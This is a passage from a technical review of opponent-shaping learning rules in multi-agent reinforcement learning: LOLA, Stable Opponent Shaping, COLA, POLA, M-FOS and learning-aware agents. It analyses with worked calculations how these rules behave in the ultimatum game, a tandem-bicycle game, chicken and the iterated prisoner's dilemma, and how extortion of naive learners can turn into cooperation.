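After ten updates, two naive learners with the same start and step size make fair offers 20% of the time and accept 87% of unfair ones. The LOLA responder instead becomes more likely to refuse unfair offers from the first update, and the proposer soon learns that fair offers earn more. The refusals initially reduce the pair's total payoff, from $7.50 to $7.36 after one update, but it rises to $9.64 by the tenth.

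### Where the responder's influence fades

The shaping term works only when the proposer mixes offers. The table shows B's update at η = 1 and p_accept = 0.5.

| p_fair | Naive part | Shaping part | B's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 | −0.018 | 0.457 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | −0.205 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | −0.205 | −0.105 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | −0.018 | 0.007 |

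When nearly all offers are unfair, B gains a lot by accepting. B also has hardly any influence on what A learns, because p_fair, A's probability of making a fair offer, changes very slowly near 0. B therefore learns to accept, much as a naive responder would. With these settings, B learns to refuse only while p_fair is between about 0.30 and 0.93.

The upper limit causes a subtler problem. As unfair offers become rarer, the gain from accepting them shrinks in proportion to their probability, but the shaping term shrinks with the square of that probability. In the run above, p_accept reaches its lowest point after nine updates, then rises slowly, taking tens of thousands of updates to pass 5/8. Unfair offers then return, and by the time they are common enough for shaping to matter, B accepts nearly nine in ten of them. B's shaping term can no longer lower the acceptance rate fast enough, so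 the pair ends at the 8/2 split. At this look-ahead rate, LOLA greatly prolongs the fair phase but does not make it permanent.

A low look-ahead rate doesn't produce even a temporary retreat. B can learn to refuse only if the rate η is above 27/80 (about 0.34), or above 0.27 if the agent keeps the "anticipate" term. This fits the simulations of the same game by Willi and colleagues. At a look-ahead rate of 0.2, all the methods they tested reached the unfair split. At a rate of 5, LOLA did not consistently reach the fair split.

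The equations suggest why a high rate gives mixed results. When both agents start at one half, A also moves towards unfair offers once η is above 2, so each agent is trying to make the other give way. If B starts out refusing often enough, A has to learn to make fair offers. If A's offers become almost entirely unfair first, B loses its influence on A and learns to accept. The random starting points in these simulations covered both cases.

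### Hutter's gradient fields

Hutter plotted how both agents move from each combination of strategies in this game, for three learning rules with η = 1. With naive learners, the responder moves towards accepting from every combination shown, whereas with LOLA learners it moves towards refusing from some of them, which matches the calculation above.

Hutter's version of LOLA adds the "anticipate" term and calculates the value after the other agent's step exactly, without the original's Taylor expansion. With both probabilities at one half, this changes B's update only from −0.25 to −0.27, but A's drops from 0.125 to almost zero. A's update shrinks because it assumes that B will take a naive step towards accepting, which makes unfair offers look more attractive, although a LOLA responder actually steps towards refusing. When p_accept is one half, B learns to refuse over nearly the same range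 as before, from about 0.27 to 0.93.

The third rule was Stable Opponent Shaping, a variant of LOLA that Letcher and colleagues designed to avoid some of its failures. Its gradient field looks much like the naive rule's, and its responder never learns to refuse. The method scales down the shaping term whenever that term would reverse the direction an agent would take from anticipation alone. For a responder with one parameter, that direction is always towards accepting, so the safeguard removes the effect that could produce fair offers.

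LOLA's results, like those of naive learning, depend on how the programmer represents a strategy. If the agents adjust their probabilities directly, B's update is

2(1 − p_fair) − 8η(5 − 2p_accept)

The game and its payoffs are unchanged, but the shaping part no longer disappears when offers are nearly all unfair or nearly all fair. If η is above 1/12, B learns to refuse regardless of the current strategies. If η is also below 5/16, A then always moves towards the fair offer, so the pair reaches the 5/5 split from any starting point and stays there.

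*LOQA* (2024) makes the same criticism of LOLA and contrasts LOLA with the method in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). That method limits how much the policy changes rather than how much its parameters change, so the result doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized.

### What LOLA has to know

A LOLA agent needs much more information about the other agent than a naive learner does, since a naive learner needs only its own payoffs and a way to estimate how they depend on its strategy.

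| Version | The other's parameters | The other's payoffs | The other's learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known | Known formula | Assumed to be naive |
| Policy gradient | Known | Seen in sampled games | Assumed to be naive |
| Opponent modelling | Estimated from moves | Known or seen in games | Assumed to be naive |

With opponent modelling, an agent looks for the parameters that make the other's observed moves most likely, and refits them as the other learns. For a memory-one policy in the IPD, this means counting how often the other player cooperates in each situation. But two players who cooperate steadily rarely see a defection, so they get little evidence of how the other would respond to one. With large neural networks, different sets of parameters can produce identical behaviour, so Foerster and colleagues point out that an agent can't recover the true parameters from moves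 alone. OpenAI adds that opponent modelling can make LOLA unstable.

The shaping term contains second derivatives of the other agent's value, so LOLA can't work from its own rewards alone. OpenAI mentions inferring the other agent's rewards and network architecture as a future extension. Even Lee and colleagues' opponent-modelling version had access to both players' payoff tables.

**Learning rule.** LOLA assumes that the other agent takes naive gradient steps, and its payoff can suffer if the other agent doesn't. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game tosses a coin between the two offers and never learns. A LOLA responder with η = 1 would still refuse unfair offers more and more often to teach it. The responder would end up averaging $2.50 per game, when it could have had $3.50 by accepting everything. The assumption is also wrong when two LOLA agents meet, although in the IPD they usually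 cooperate anyway.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists among LOLA's main limitations that it assumes a learning rule for the other agent, relies on noisy second derivatives, and accounts only for the immediate effect on the other agent's learning. The slow return to unfair offers in the ultimatum game illustrates the last limitation. By accepting slightly more of the rare unfair offers, the responder gains a little now but eventually loses its equal share. LOLA doesn't account for that loss because it comes thousands of updates later, and the rule looks only one step ahead.

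## When both agents shape each other

LOLA rests on an argument that two agents can come to cooperate out of self-interest alone. For agent 1 in the IPD, the argument has four premises:

- What agent 2 learns will affect agent 1's payoff.
- Agent 2 is a naive learner, so it will move in whatever direction currently raises its own payoff.
- Agent 1 can calculate how its own strategy changes that direction.
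- If agent 1 treats a cooperator better than a defector, agent 2 will gain by moving towards cooperation.

Agent 1 therefore gains by learning to reciprocate. If agent 2 makes the same calculation, it learns to reciprocate too, and the two cooperate. But each agent's calculation assumes that the other is a naive learner, which is false when both make the calculation.

The mistake does little harm in the IPD. A LOLA agent's update still includes the naive term, so a partner that rewards cooperation gives it more reason to cooperate, even if its full update differs from the one its partner predicted. In other games, each agent may expect a concession that the other won't make.

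### The tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, devised a game in which this happens. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle, facing opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Written as payoffs, the game is

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)²

V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but when both do, they work against each other and both incur the penalty (x + y)². Their total payoff, 2s − 2s², depends only on the sum s = x + y. It is highest at s = 1/2, where the riders average 0.25 each.

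Both naive gradients are 2 − 2s, so naive learners stop at s = 1 and average 0. Every pair of forces with s = 1 is a stable fixed point, meaning neither naive learner moves from it and small disturbances don't grow.

A LOLA rider also accounts for how its own push changes the other rider's next step. If rider 1 pushes one unit harder, rider 2's predicted naive step falls by 2η, where η is the look-ahead rate. Each unit that rider 2 gives up is worth 2s to rider 1. The shaping term is therefore 4ηs, which is positive at s = 1, so rider 1 pushes harder to make rider 2 ease off. Rider 2 does the same, and both end up worse off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

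Their version of LOLA keeps the "anticipate" term and comes to rest at

s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η)

when η is below 1/4. At η = 0.1 the sum is 4/3, and the riders average −4/9 each. If η is between 1/4 and 1/2 and both forces start near zero, they grow without limit.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

The simplest repair is to remove the shaping term and keep only anticipation. The resulting method, LookAhead, has the same fixed points as naive learning. Letcher and colleagues proved that it converges to the stable ones from nearby starts, apart from some degenerate cases. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the IPD because they lack the shaping term that makes reciprocity worth learning.

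Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) is a compromise. It multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1 and recalculates p at every step. Two limits apply to p:

- If shaping works against the LookAhead step, p must be small enough that shaping cancels no more than a chosen fraction of that step.
- If the length of the naive gradient, g, falls below a chosen threshold, p can't exceed g². Shaping therefore fades out as the agents approach a fixed point.

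SOS has the same convergence guarantee as LookAhead when learning steps are small. In 300 runs of the tandem game at a learning rate of 0.1, SOS pairs averaged 0 each, as naive learners would. In the IPD they mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned almost the same as LOLA pairs.

A stable fixed point isn't necessarily a good outcome. In the tandem game, it leaves each rider 0.25 below the best they could do. In the ultimatum game, the safeguard can prevent the responder from learning to refuse.

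Hutter's gradient field plots showed this for a version of SOS in which each player calculates its own p. The responder has only one parameter, so its SOS step can't point in the opposite direction to its LookAhead step, which always points towards accepting.

For example, suppose both probabilities are one half, η = 1, and shaping may cancel at most half of the LookAhead step. The LookAhead step is 0.22 and the full shaping term is −0.49. LOLA adds the two, which moves the responder 0.27 towards refusing. SOS shrinks the shaping term to at most 0.11 in magnitude, so the responder moves at least 0.11 towards accepting.

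The original SOS calculates one p for both players together, and this safeguard can fail. If p_fair is 0.8 and p_accept is 0.2, the proposer's LookAhead step is much larger than the responder's and dominates the joint calculation. Shaping then keeps its full strength, and the responder moves by −0.11, towards refusing. Hutter's result therefore depends on applying the safeguard to each player separately, which he did because a shared p would require the two agents to coordinate.

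### Higher-order LOLA

SOS still treats the other agent as naive. Higher-order LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues proposed alongside the original rule, corrects this assumption instead. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that the other is an ordinary LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes that the other is second-order, and so on. In the notation of Willi and colleagues, rewritten for payoffs, agent 1's step at order n + 1 is

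h₁⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = η∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂⁽ⁿ⁾)

where order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. At every finite order, two identical agents still underestimate each other by one level. If the steps settle down as the order rises, two agents using the limit predict each other correctly.

The steps don't always converge. In the tandem game with η = 1, starting from s = 1, the steps at orders 0 to 3 are 0, 4, 12 and 28. Each agent expects a bigger concession than at the previous order and so pushes harder. The recursion converges in this game only if η is below 3/8.

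This fits the measurements of Willi and colleagues, who calculated how far each method's assumed step was from the real one. At η = 0.1, the error was 0.08 for LOLA and 0.000002 for sixth-order LOLA. At η = 1, it was 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA. Higher orders also require higher derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

### Learning consistent updates

COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks for the end point directly. Let f₁ and f₂ be functions that give each agent's step for any pair of strategies. They are consistent if, for all θ₁ and θ₂,

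f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = η∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = η∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)

Each agent must take the gradient step it would take if it knew the other agent's real step and how changing its own strategy would change that step. Willi and colleagues use the same rate η for the assumed step and the real one.

COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as two small neural networks. A program draws random pairs of strategies, measures the gap between the two sides of each equation, and adjusts the networks to reduce it. For the ultimatum game and the IPD, it draws parameters between −7 and 7, which covers nearly the whole range of probabilities. After training, the networks update the agents' strategies in the game. The method needs only second derivatives, and it can find a solution where higher-order LOLA diverges.

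### Why consistent riders still push

Researchers had suspected that LOLA agents leave stable fixed points because they misjudge each other. Willi and colleagues disproved this with the tandem game. At η = 1, one consistent pair of updates is

f₁ = f₂ = −2(s + 1)

To check this, we add rider 2's step to the sum in rider 1's payoff, which becomes 2x − (s + 2)². Its gradient with respect to x is 2 − 2(s + 2) = −2(s + 1), which is f₁. But at every stable fixed point s = 1, so each rider's step is −4 and the riders move away even though they predict each other perfectly.

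The same equations have another solution, f₁ = f₂ = 1 − s/2, so consistency doesn't determine a single way of learning. Riders who use this solution settle at s = 2 and average −2 each.

Willi and colleagues also proved that, at any look-ahead rate, a linear consistent solution can preserve at most one of the game's stable fixed points. Their proof shows where the arrogance comes from. If the solution preserved two, it would have to preserve the whole line s = 1. Rider 2's step would then have the form k(s − 1), and by the first equation, rider 1's step at s = 1 would be −2ηk.

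This is zero only if k = 0, which means rider 2 never moves. But then rider 1 would take ordinary naive steps and ease off when pushed, so rider 2 would gain by pushing and wouldn't stay still. In general, if a rider really does ease off when pushed, the other rider gains by pushing, and a more accurate prediction doesn't change that.

Consistency does reduce the losses. At η = 0.1, the equations' solution closest to naive learning gives a sum of about 1.17 and an average payoff of −0.2, compared with −0.44 for LOLA riders at the same rate.

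### COLA in the two games

Willi and colleagues tested COLA in both main games, with ten runs per setting. They compared it with LOLA, higher-order LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent, which anticipates the other agent's step but doesn't shape it.

| Game | Look-ahead rate | COLA | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 0.2 | Unfair split | Unfair split |
| Ultimatum | 5 | Fair split consistently | None reaches the fair split consistently |
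| IPD | 0.03 | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
| IPD | 1 | Near-optimal total, noisy tit-for-tat | LOLA and SOS learn tit-for-tat, higher-order LOLA diverges, competitive gradient descent defects |

COLA therefore improves on LOLA in the ultimatum game but not in the IPD, where LOLA already finds a cleaner form of reciprocity. The IPD is also a weaker test of consistency, because COLA's networks have to handle ten parameters instead of two and solved the equations much less accurately. The remaining error was 1.06 at a rate of 1, compared with 0.0004 in the ultimatum game at a rate of 1.1.

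The fair splits probably arise because a consistent proposer predicts refusals correctly, whereas a LOLA proposer expects the responder to accept more. Willi and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

Even exact consistency probably wouldn't make the fair split permanent when the agents use logistic parameters, because the responder still loses influence as unfair offers become rare. At a rate of 5, the pull toward accepting becomes stronger than the pull toward rejecting once unfair offers fall below about 1%, although the acceptance rate could then take far longer to reach 5/8 than any of these experiments lasted.

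Better prediction also helps in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the version Willi and colleagues used, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and a driver who swerves alone loses 1. At a high look-ahead rate, SOS and the original form of LOLA crashed, while COLA swerved.

Hutter found the same problem with SOS in another version of chicken. When both drivers are going straight, each would do better to swerve. But an agent that expects the other to swerve next has a reason to keep going, and SOS preserves the direction that results from this expectation. LOLA also swerved in the tests by Willi and colleagues when it calculated the effect of the other agent's step exactly instead of using a straight-line approximation, so consistency isn't the only solution.

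### Proximal LOLA

Neither SOS nor COLA fixes another weakness of LOLA. The outcome can depend on how the programmer represents a strategy, as it does in the ultimatum game. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* shows this in the IPD with a seemingly harmless change to the representation.

Normally, each of the five parameters controls one probability in a memory-one policy. In the altered version, the parameter for the case in which the agent cooperated and the other defected also affects the other four probabilities. Raising it by 1 lowers the log-odds of cooperation by 2 in each of those four cases. The game, its payoffs and the strategies the agents can represent are unchanged. LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs with the usual parameters and in none of the runs with the altered ones.

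Proximal LOLA, or POLA, limits changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. Agent 1 chooses its new parameters θ₁′ to maximise

V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β × D(old policy, new policy)

where D measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities and β sets the penalty for changing them. The parameters θ₂′ are agent 2's predicted response to θ₁′, which solves the same kind of problem for agent 2 but with agent 1's strategy held fixed. Everything in the formula depends on behaviour alone. If the best choice is unique, two agents that behave identically therefore still behave identically after the update, however the programmer has represented them.

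Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so practical versions of POLA approximate it with many small gradient steps, often using many simulated games per update. One such version kept most of its success with the altered parameters. Another used neural networks that read the whole history of play. Over ten training runs, POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against an opponent that always defected. LOLA pairs often learned to defect.

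The paper's experiments cover the IPD and the Coin Game, but a calculation for the ultimatum game suggests that POLA could matter even more there. For small steps, and without the "anticipate" term, the responder learns to refuse when

8η(5 − 2p_accept)p_fair > 2

LOLA's influence fades when unfair offers are rare, but with POLA the benefit of shaping and the gain from accepting shrink at the same rate. For a fair comparison, η is set so that both methods predict the same step by a proposer who makes fair offers half the time. If p_accept is one half, a LOLA responder with a rate of 1 learns to refuse only while p_fair is between about 0.30 and 0.93. The matching POLA responder learns to refuse whenever p_fair is above 0.25. Because that range has no upper limit, the POLA responder wouldn't drift back towards accepting, and the fair split could last.

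POLA isn't consistent, because each agent assumes that the other ignores its own influence. COLA is consistent, but its updates depend on the choice of parameters, a problem that POLA fixes. Combining the two was still a suggestion for future work when the POLA paper appeared. SOS, COLA and POLA also need the other agent's payoffs and learning rule, and either its parameters or a fitted model of its policy. By contrast, the update rule that Lee and colleagues discovered in 2026 uses only the agent's own experience once it is deployed.

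### Putting weight on the other's payoff

In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead change what the agents are trying to achieve. Agent 1 maximises V₁ + c₁V₂, where the weight c₁ is positive if it values the other's payoff and negative if it wants to reduce that payoff. Agent 2 has its own weight. The agents update their strategies with SOS while learning their weights. To learn its weight, each agent estimates how the other's weight has been changing in response to changes in its own.

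In the tandem game, both weights settled at about 1, so both riders were maximising the total. The riders reached s = 1/2 and averaged about 0.25 each. In the IPD, the agents learned weights of 0.61 and 0.65 and cooperated fully, but LOLA and SOS agents also cooperated fully in the same experiments.

The ultimatum game gave the following average payoffs in dollars over 100 runs.

| Method | Proposer | Responder |
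|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 5.66 | 4.33 |
| Fixed weights of 1 and −1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| LOLA | 6.98 | 2.89 |
| SOS | 7.01 | 2.81 |

The proposer's average learned weight was 1.49. A proposer with weight c values the fair split at 5 + 5c and an accepted unfair split at 8 + 2c, so it prefers the fair split if c is above 1. At 1.49, it values a dollar for the responder more than a dollar for itself, so it has a reason to share equally even with a responder who would accept any offer.

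The fixed weights lead to fairness in another way. A proposer with a weight of 1 maximizes only the total payoff, but a responder with a weight of −1 values an accepted 8/2 split at 2 − 8 = −6. Rejecting the split is worth 0, so the responder rejects it, and the proposer has to offer half.

These agents are no longer purely self-interested, so they don't show that self-interest leads to fairness. They don't choose their weights for selfish reasons either, because the learning rule adjusts c₁ to improve V₁ + c₁V₂ rather than agent 1's own payoff. An agent that already values the other's payoff therefore counts it when judging how much weight to give it. The approach also depends on the other agent adjusting a weight. In the tandem game, a LOLA agent, which has no such weight, exploited the cooperative rider.

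### The choice of learning rule as a game

The owner who chooses an agent's learning rule may care only about how well their own agent does. Hutter treats this choice as a game between the agents' owners. In the tandem game, he paired LOLA and SOS agents with copies of themselves and with each other, over 100 runs at a rate of 0.1. Two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but an owner did better with LOLA whichever rule the other owner chose. Choosing a learning rule for this game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which SOS is the cooperative choice.

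In these equations, an SOS rider eases off whenever s is above 1, while a LOLA rider keeps pushing harder until s reaches about 1.3, so they never both stop. The LOLA rider's force keeps rising and the SOS rider's keeps falling. With every update, the LOLA rider gains more and the SOS rider loses more.

Foerster and colleagues suggested that two agents using LOLA are in a stable equilibrium among gradient-based learning rules, because a more elaborate exploiter gained nothing against LOLA in the IPD. This stability would be desirable in the IPD, where LOLA pairs cooperate. In the tandem game, neither owner gains by switching from LOLA to SOS alone, so both stay in the worse outcome. Hutter concludes that competing owners will probably choose LOLA unless they can coordinate.

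Hutter also studied a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent can predict the other's move and respond to it. The owners chose a look-ahead rate of 1, 3, 10 or 30, and mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 30. A rate of 3 was close to the best choice against every alternative. Two LOLA agents with that rate scored 29.8 each, while two with a rate of 30 scored only 23.9. An owner therefore has little to gain from choosing a higher rate than the other owner, and choosing an agent is an easier problem than the dilemma the agents face.

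The results were worse in chicken, where each agent again earned 30 if both swerved. A LOLA agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against one with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. It could also take advantage of agents with higher rates, so both owners had a reason to choose a rate of 3. When both did, their agents averaged 21.2 each.

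## How extortion of naive learners can turn into cooperation

An agent that can predict how its partner learns can use this ability to reach an equal division, or it can reward the partner just enough to keep it cooperating and take most of the gains for itself, which game theorists call extortion. Several experiments nevertheless suggest that extortion can lead to cooperation, because agents that have learned to extort naive learners begin to cooperate when they face each other.

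### Press and Dyson's linear relation

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered extortion strategies in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Strategies that do this have the name "zero-determinant", after a step in the proof. If player X extorts player Y, the relation is

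V_X − P = χ(V_Y − P)

where P is the payoff from mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Whatever Y does, X gains χ times as much over mutual defection as Y does. The relation is exact in an endless game without discounting and approximate when γ is close to 1. Setting χ = 1 gives tit-for-tat.

To build such a strategy, X calculates a number D for each possible result of the previous round:

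D = (X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P)

X's probability of cooperating next is then φD if X just defected and 1 + φD if X just cooperated. The constant φ is positive and small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. The table shows the calculation for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with χ = 3 and φ = 1/13. X's move comes first in each pair.

| Previous round | D | X's probability of cooperating |
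|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 0.692 |
| CD | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| DC | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/13 = 0.538 |
| DD | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The construction works because, in a long game, X's average probability of cooperating in the next round equals the share of rounds in which X cooperates. In each round, X's probability of cooperating next differs by φD from X's current move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. D must therefore average zero, which is the linear relation. Four kinds of partner would get the following average payoffs.

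| What Y does | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Y does best by always cooperating, although X still defects in 36% of rounds and earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Raising χ weakens Y's incentive to cooperate. At χ = 10, if Y always cooperates, X earns 4.13 and Y earns 1.31. Cooperation then raises Y's payoff by only 0.31, so a naive learner has much less reason to move towards it.

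Two extortioners do badly against each other. If both use χ = 3, each player's gain over mutual defection has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they defect forever and earn 1 each. Extortion can therefore turn into cooperation only if the extortioners keep learning.

### Agents that plan over many updates

LOLA accounts only for its partner's next update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent, M-FOS, to maximise its payoff over 100 updates. The paper treats the learning process as a meta-game in which each move is the choice of a policy for one complete IPD. M-FOS sees the memory-one policies that both players used in the last IPD and chooses its own policy for the next. After each IPD, M-FOS receives its payoff and the partner updates by its own learning rule. After 100 moves, the process restarts with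 new random policies.

M-FOS learns to make these choices by trial and error, using either a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates. It therefore needs no second derivatives and no information about the partner's payoffs or learning rule, though in the IPD it does observe the partner's policy. The table gives average payoffs per round in the version of the game that Foerster and colleagues used: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator.

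| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner earns less against M-FOS than it would by always defecting. No fixed extortion strategy could keep its payoff that low, because defection guarantees at least −2. M-FOS can because it changes its policy as the naive learner adapts. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection, dropping each one just as the learner adjusts to it.

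To remove this delay, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay almost on a straight line, as extortion requires. If the partner always cooperated, this average would mean that M-FOS cooperated in 71% of rounds and the partner averaged −1.58. The extortion factor would then be about 3, close to that of the strategy worked out above.

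The result against LOLA is less robust. The M-FOS agent trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, but when the reinforcement learning algorithm was used instead, both agents scored close to −1. One success is enough to show that LOLA can be exploited, although the exploiter Foerster and colleagues tried had failed.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat, but only after a special training schedule. Each agent first played only naive learners, and Lu and colleagues then gradually replaced them all with M-FOS agents. They introduced the schedule because learning in the meta-game is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start. They largely left open why the schedule ends in cooperation when its opening phase teaches agents to exploit.

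### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on "learning-aware" agents, which maximise their total payoff over a series of updates by a naive partner. In the simplest version of the experiments, each learning-aware agent keeps a memory-one policy fixed while its partner learns, then improves the policy using exact gradients. An agent receives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

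Against naive learners, these agents learned to extort, even if they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues compared the learned policies with Press and Dyson's formula in 64 runs. Extortion strategies fitted the learned policies well but random policies badly. The match isn't exact, partly because the agents were also trying to make the naive learner cooperate quickly, whereas the formula concerns only long-run payoffs.

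When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, both policies became cooperative. The linear relation helps explain why. Suppose two players both use the χ = 3 strategy above and are stuck in mutual defection, earning 1 each. If one begins to cooperate after 10% of mutual defections, its own payoff rises to about 1.13 and the other's to about 1.40. A self-interested learner makes this change because its own payoff rises, even though the other player gains three times as much. If both players make it, each earns about 1.46.

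In this version of the experiment, the two agents take ordinary naive steps when they face each other. Such steps usually lead to defection when agents start from random policies. But these agents have already learned to reward cooperation through extorting naive learners, so the same steps lead them to cooperate.

The payoff structure of the IPD matters for this result. In chicken, two agents crash if each tries to make the other give way. When Lu and colleagues tested two LOLA agents in chicken, the agents averaged a payoff of −85.96, where a crash gives each driver −100.

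### Why the group has to be mixed

Training first against naive learners and then against equals requires someone to manage the switch. Meulemans and colleagues found that a constant mixture of both kinds of partner also works. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other when each agent's updates combined what it learned from naive partners and from another learning-aware agent. Extortion was profitable against the naive partners, which kept the agents away from mutual defection, and playing against other learning-aware agents pushed them from extortion towards cooperation.

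Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. A learning-aware agent discovers the benefit of shaping by watching a partner change during the series of games over which it adds up its payoff. Other learning-aware agents don't update until that series is over, so they behave like fixed opponents within it, and the agent gets no evidence that its defection will affect what they do later.

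Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group, because a permanent defector can do better by sometimes cooperating after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. This change has no effect against another permanent defector, since that situation never arises, but it rewards a naive learner for cooperating. In eight runs, agents that started with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation soon learned to shape naive partners and, after a longer delay, moved to full cooperation with each other. Agents that started with tit-for-tat also changed their policies, because other policies shape naive learners faster, but they continued to cooperate fully with each other.

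The results also held when the agents had recurrent neural networks, which can use a long history of play, and learned from sampled games. Each match consisted of 20 ten-round IPDs, and naive partners updated after each IPD. The learning-aware agents met a naive partner 75% of the time and had to infer each partner's type from its behaviour. They learned to extort the naive learners and to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the naive learners, cooperation failed again.

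These experiments required a new update rule, because the M-FOS rule left the whole group defecting. A naive learner in this setting plays 16 games in parallel and learns from all of them together. One action in one game changes the learner only slightly, but that change affects all 16 games that follow. The M-FOS rule gives the current game's payoff 16 times too much weight relative to later games, so the immediate gain from defecting outweighs the benefit of shaping. Meulemans and colleagues corrected the weighting. Lu and colleagues hadn't encountered the problem in the IPD because they calculated payoffs exactly.

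### How LOLA manages without naive learners

LOLA seems to contradict this account, since two LOLA agents cooperate with no naive learner present. Meulemans and colleagues reply that each LOLA agent simulates one. To calculate its update, the agent simulates a naive learner taking one learning step from the partner's actual policy. This simulated learning gives the agent an incentive to shape its partner. Because one step leaves the simulated learner close to the real partner, the agent is also responding to an agent that is trying to extort it.

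If this explanation is right, LOLA should fail when it looks too many steps ahead, because the imagined learner then has little in common with the real partner. The researchers varied the number of steps from 1 to 20. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked 20 steps ahead got low payoffs.

To check whether these agents had low payoffs because they had simply learned to defect, Meulemans and colleagues froze one of the 20-step policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into cooperating on unequal terms, so the original pair had been trying to extort each other. Adding the naive gradient, which responds to the partner's actual policy, improved the results of agents that looked many steps ahead. A short horizon therefore helps LOLA agents cooperate in the IPD, although it eventually makes a LOLA responder lose its equal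 share in the ultimatum game.

### Learning within a single game

Both M-FOS and the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues depend on a division between partners that update quickly and agents that update slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents use sequence models, neural networks that take in the whole history of a game and can adapt to a partner during play without changing their parameters. This kind of adaptation is called in-context learning.

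Each agent played 100-round IPDs, half against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy with its five probabilities drawn at random. The agent didn't know which kind of opponent it had. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and with a new one in which the sequence model also predicts how the game will continue. The results cover ten runs.

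Two changes brought back mutual defection. The first removed the random policies, so agents trained only against another learner. The second kept the mixture but revealed the opponent at the start, either by giving the agent the fixed policy's five probabilities or by indicating that it faced another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to infer its opponent's strategy during the game, so it doesn't learn to adapt in the way another agent could exploit.

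Weis and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation separately:

- They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and move to the best response.
- They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, drawing the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms.
- They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and their parameter updates then made the change lasting.

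In the account of Meulemans and colleagues, the same agent is therefore open to extortion, because it adapts within a game, and learns to extort, because its parameters change between games. Unlike naive learners, the random policies never learn. They are included to make adaptation worthwhile, but they do not teach cooperation directly, since defection is the best response to most of them.

The last step was less reliable with the standard algorithm. Pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into defection. The extortioners trained with this algorithm were also harsher, earning about 1.25 per round from the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 with the new algorithm. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round. The game also has a fixed last round, so a sufficiently capable agent could learn to defect at the end and reason backwards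 from there. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to treat the game as endless, but larger models might not treat it that way.

### Equal payoffs first, then a larger total

Extortion isn't the only way to give a selfish learner a reason to cooperate. The "fairness-mediated" learner of McAvoy and colleagues mostly tries to raise the total when payoffs are close and to reduce the gap when they are far apart. It repeatedly tests a small random change to its memory-one strategy against one of these two aims. The probability of judging the change by the total is

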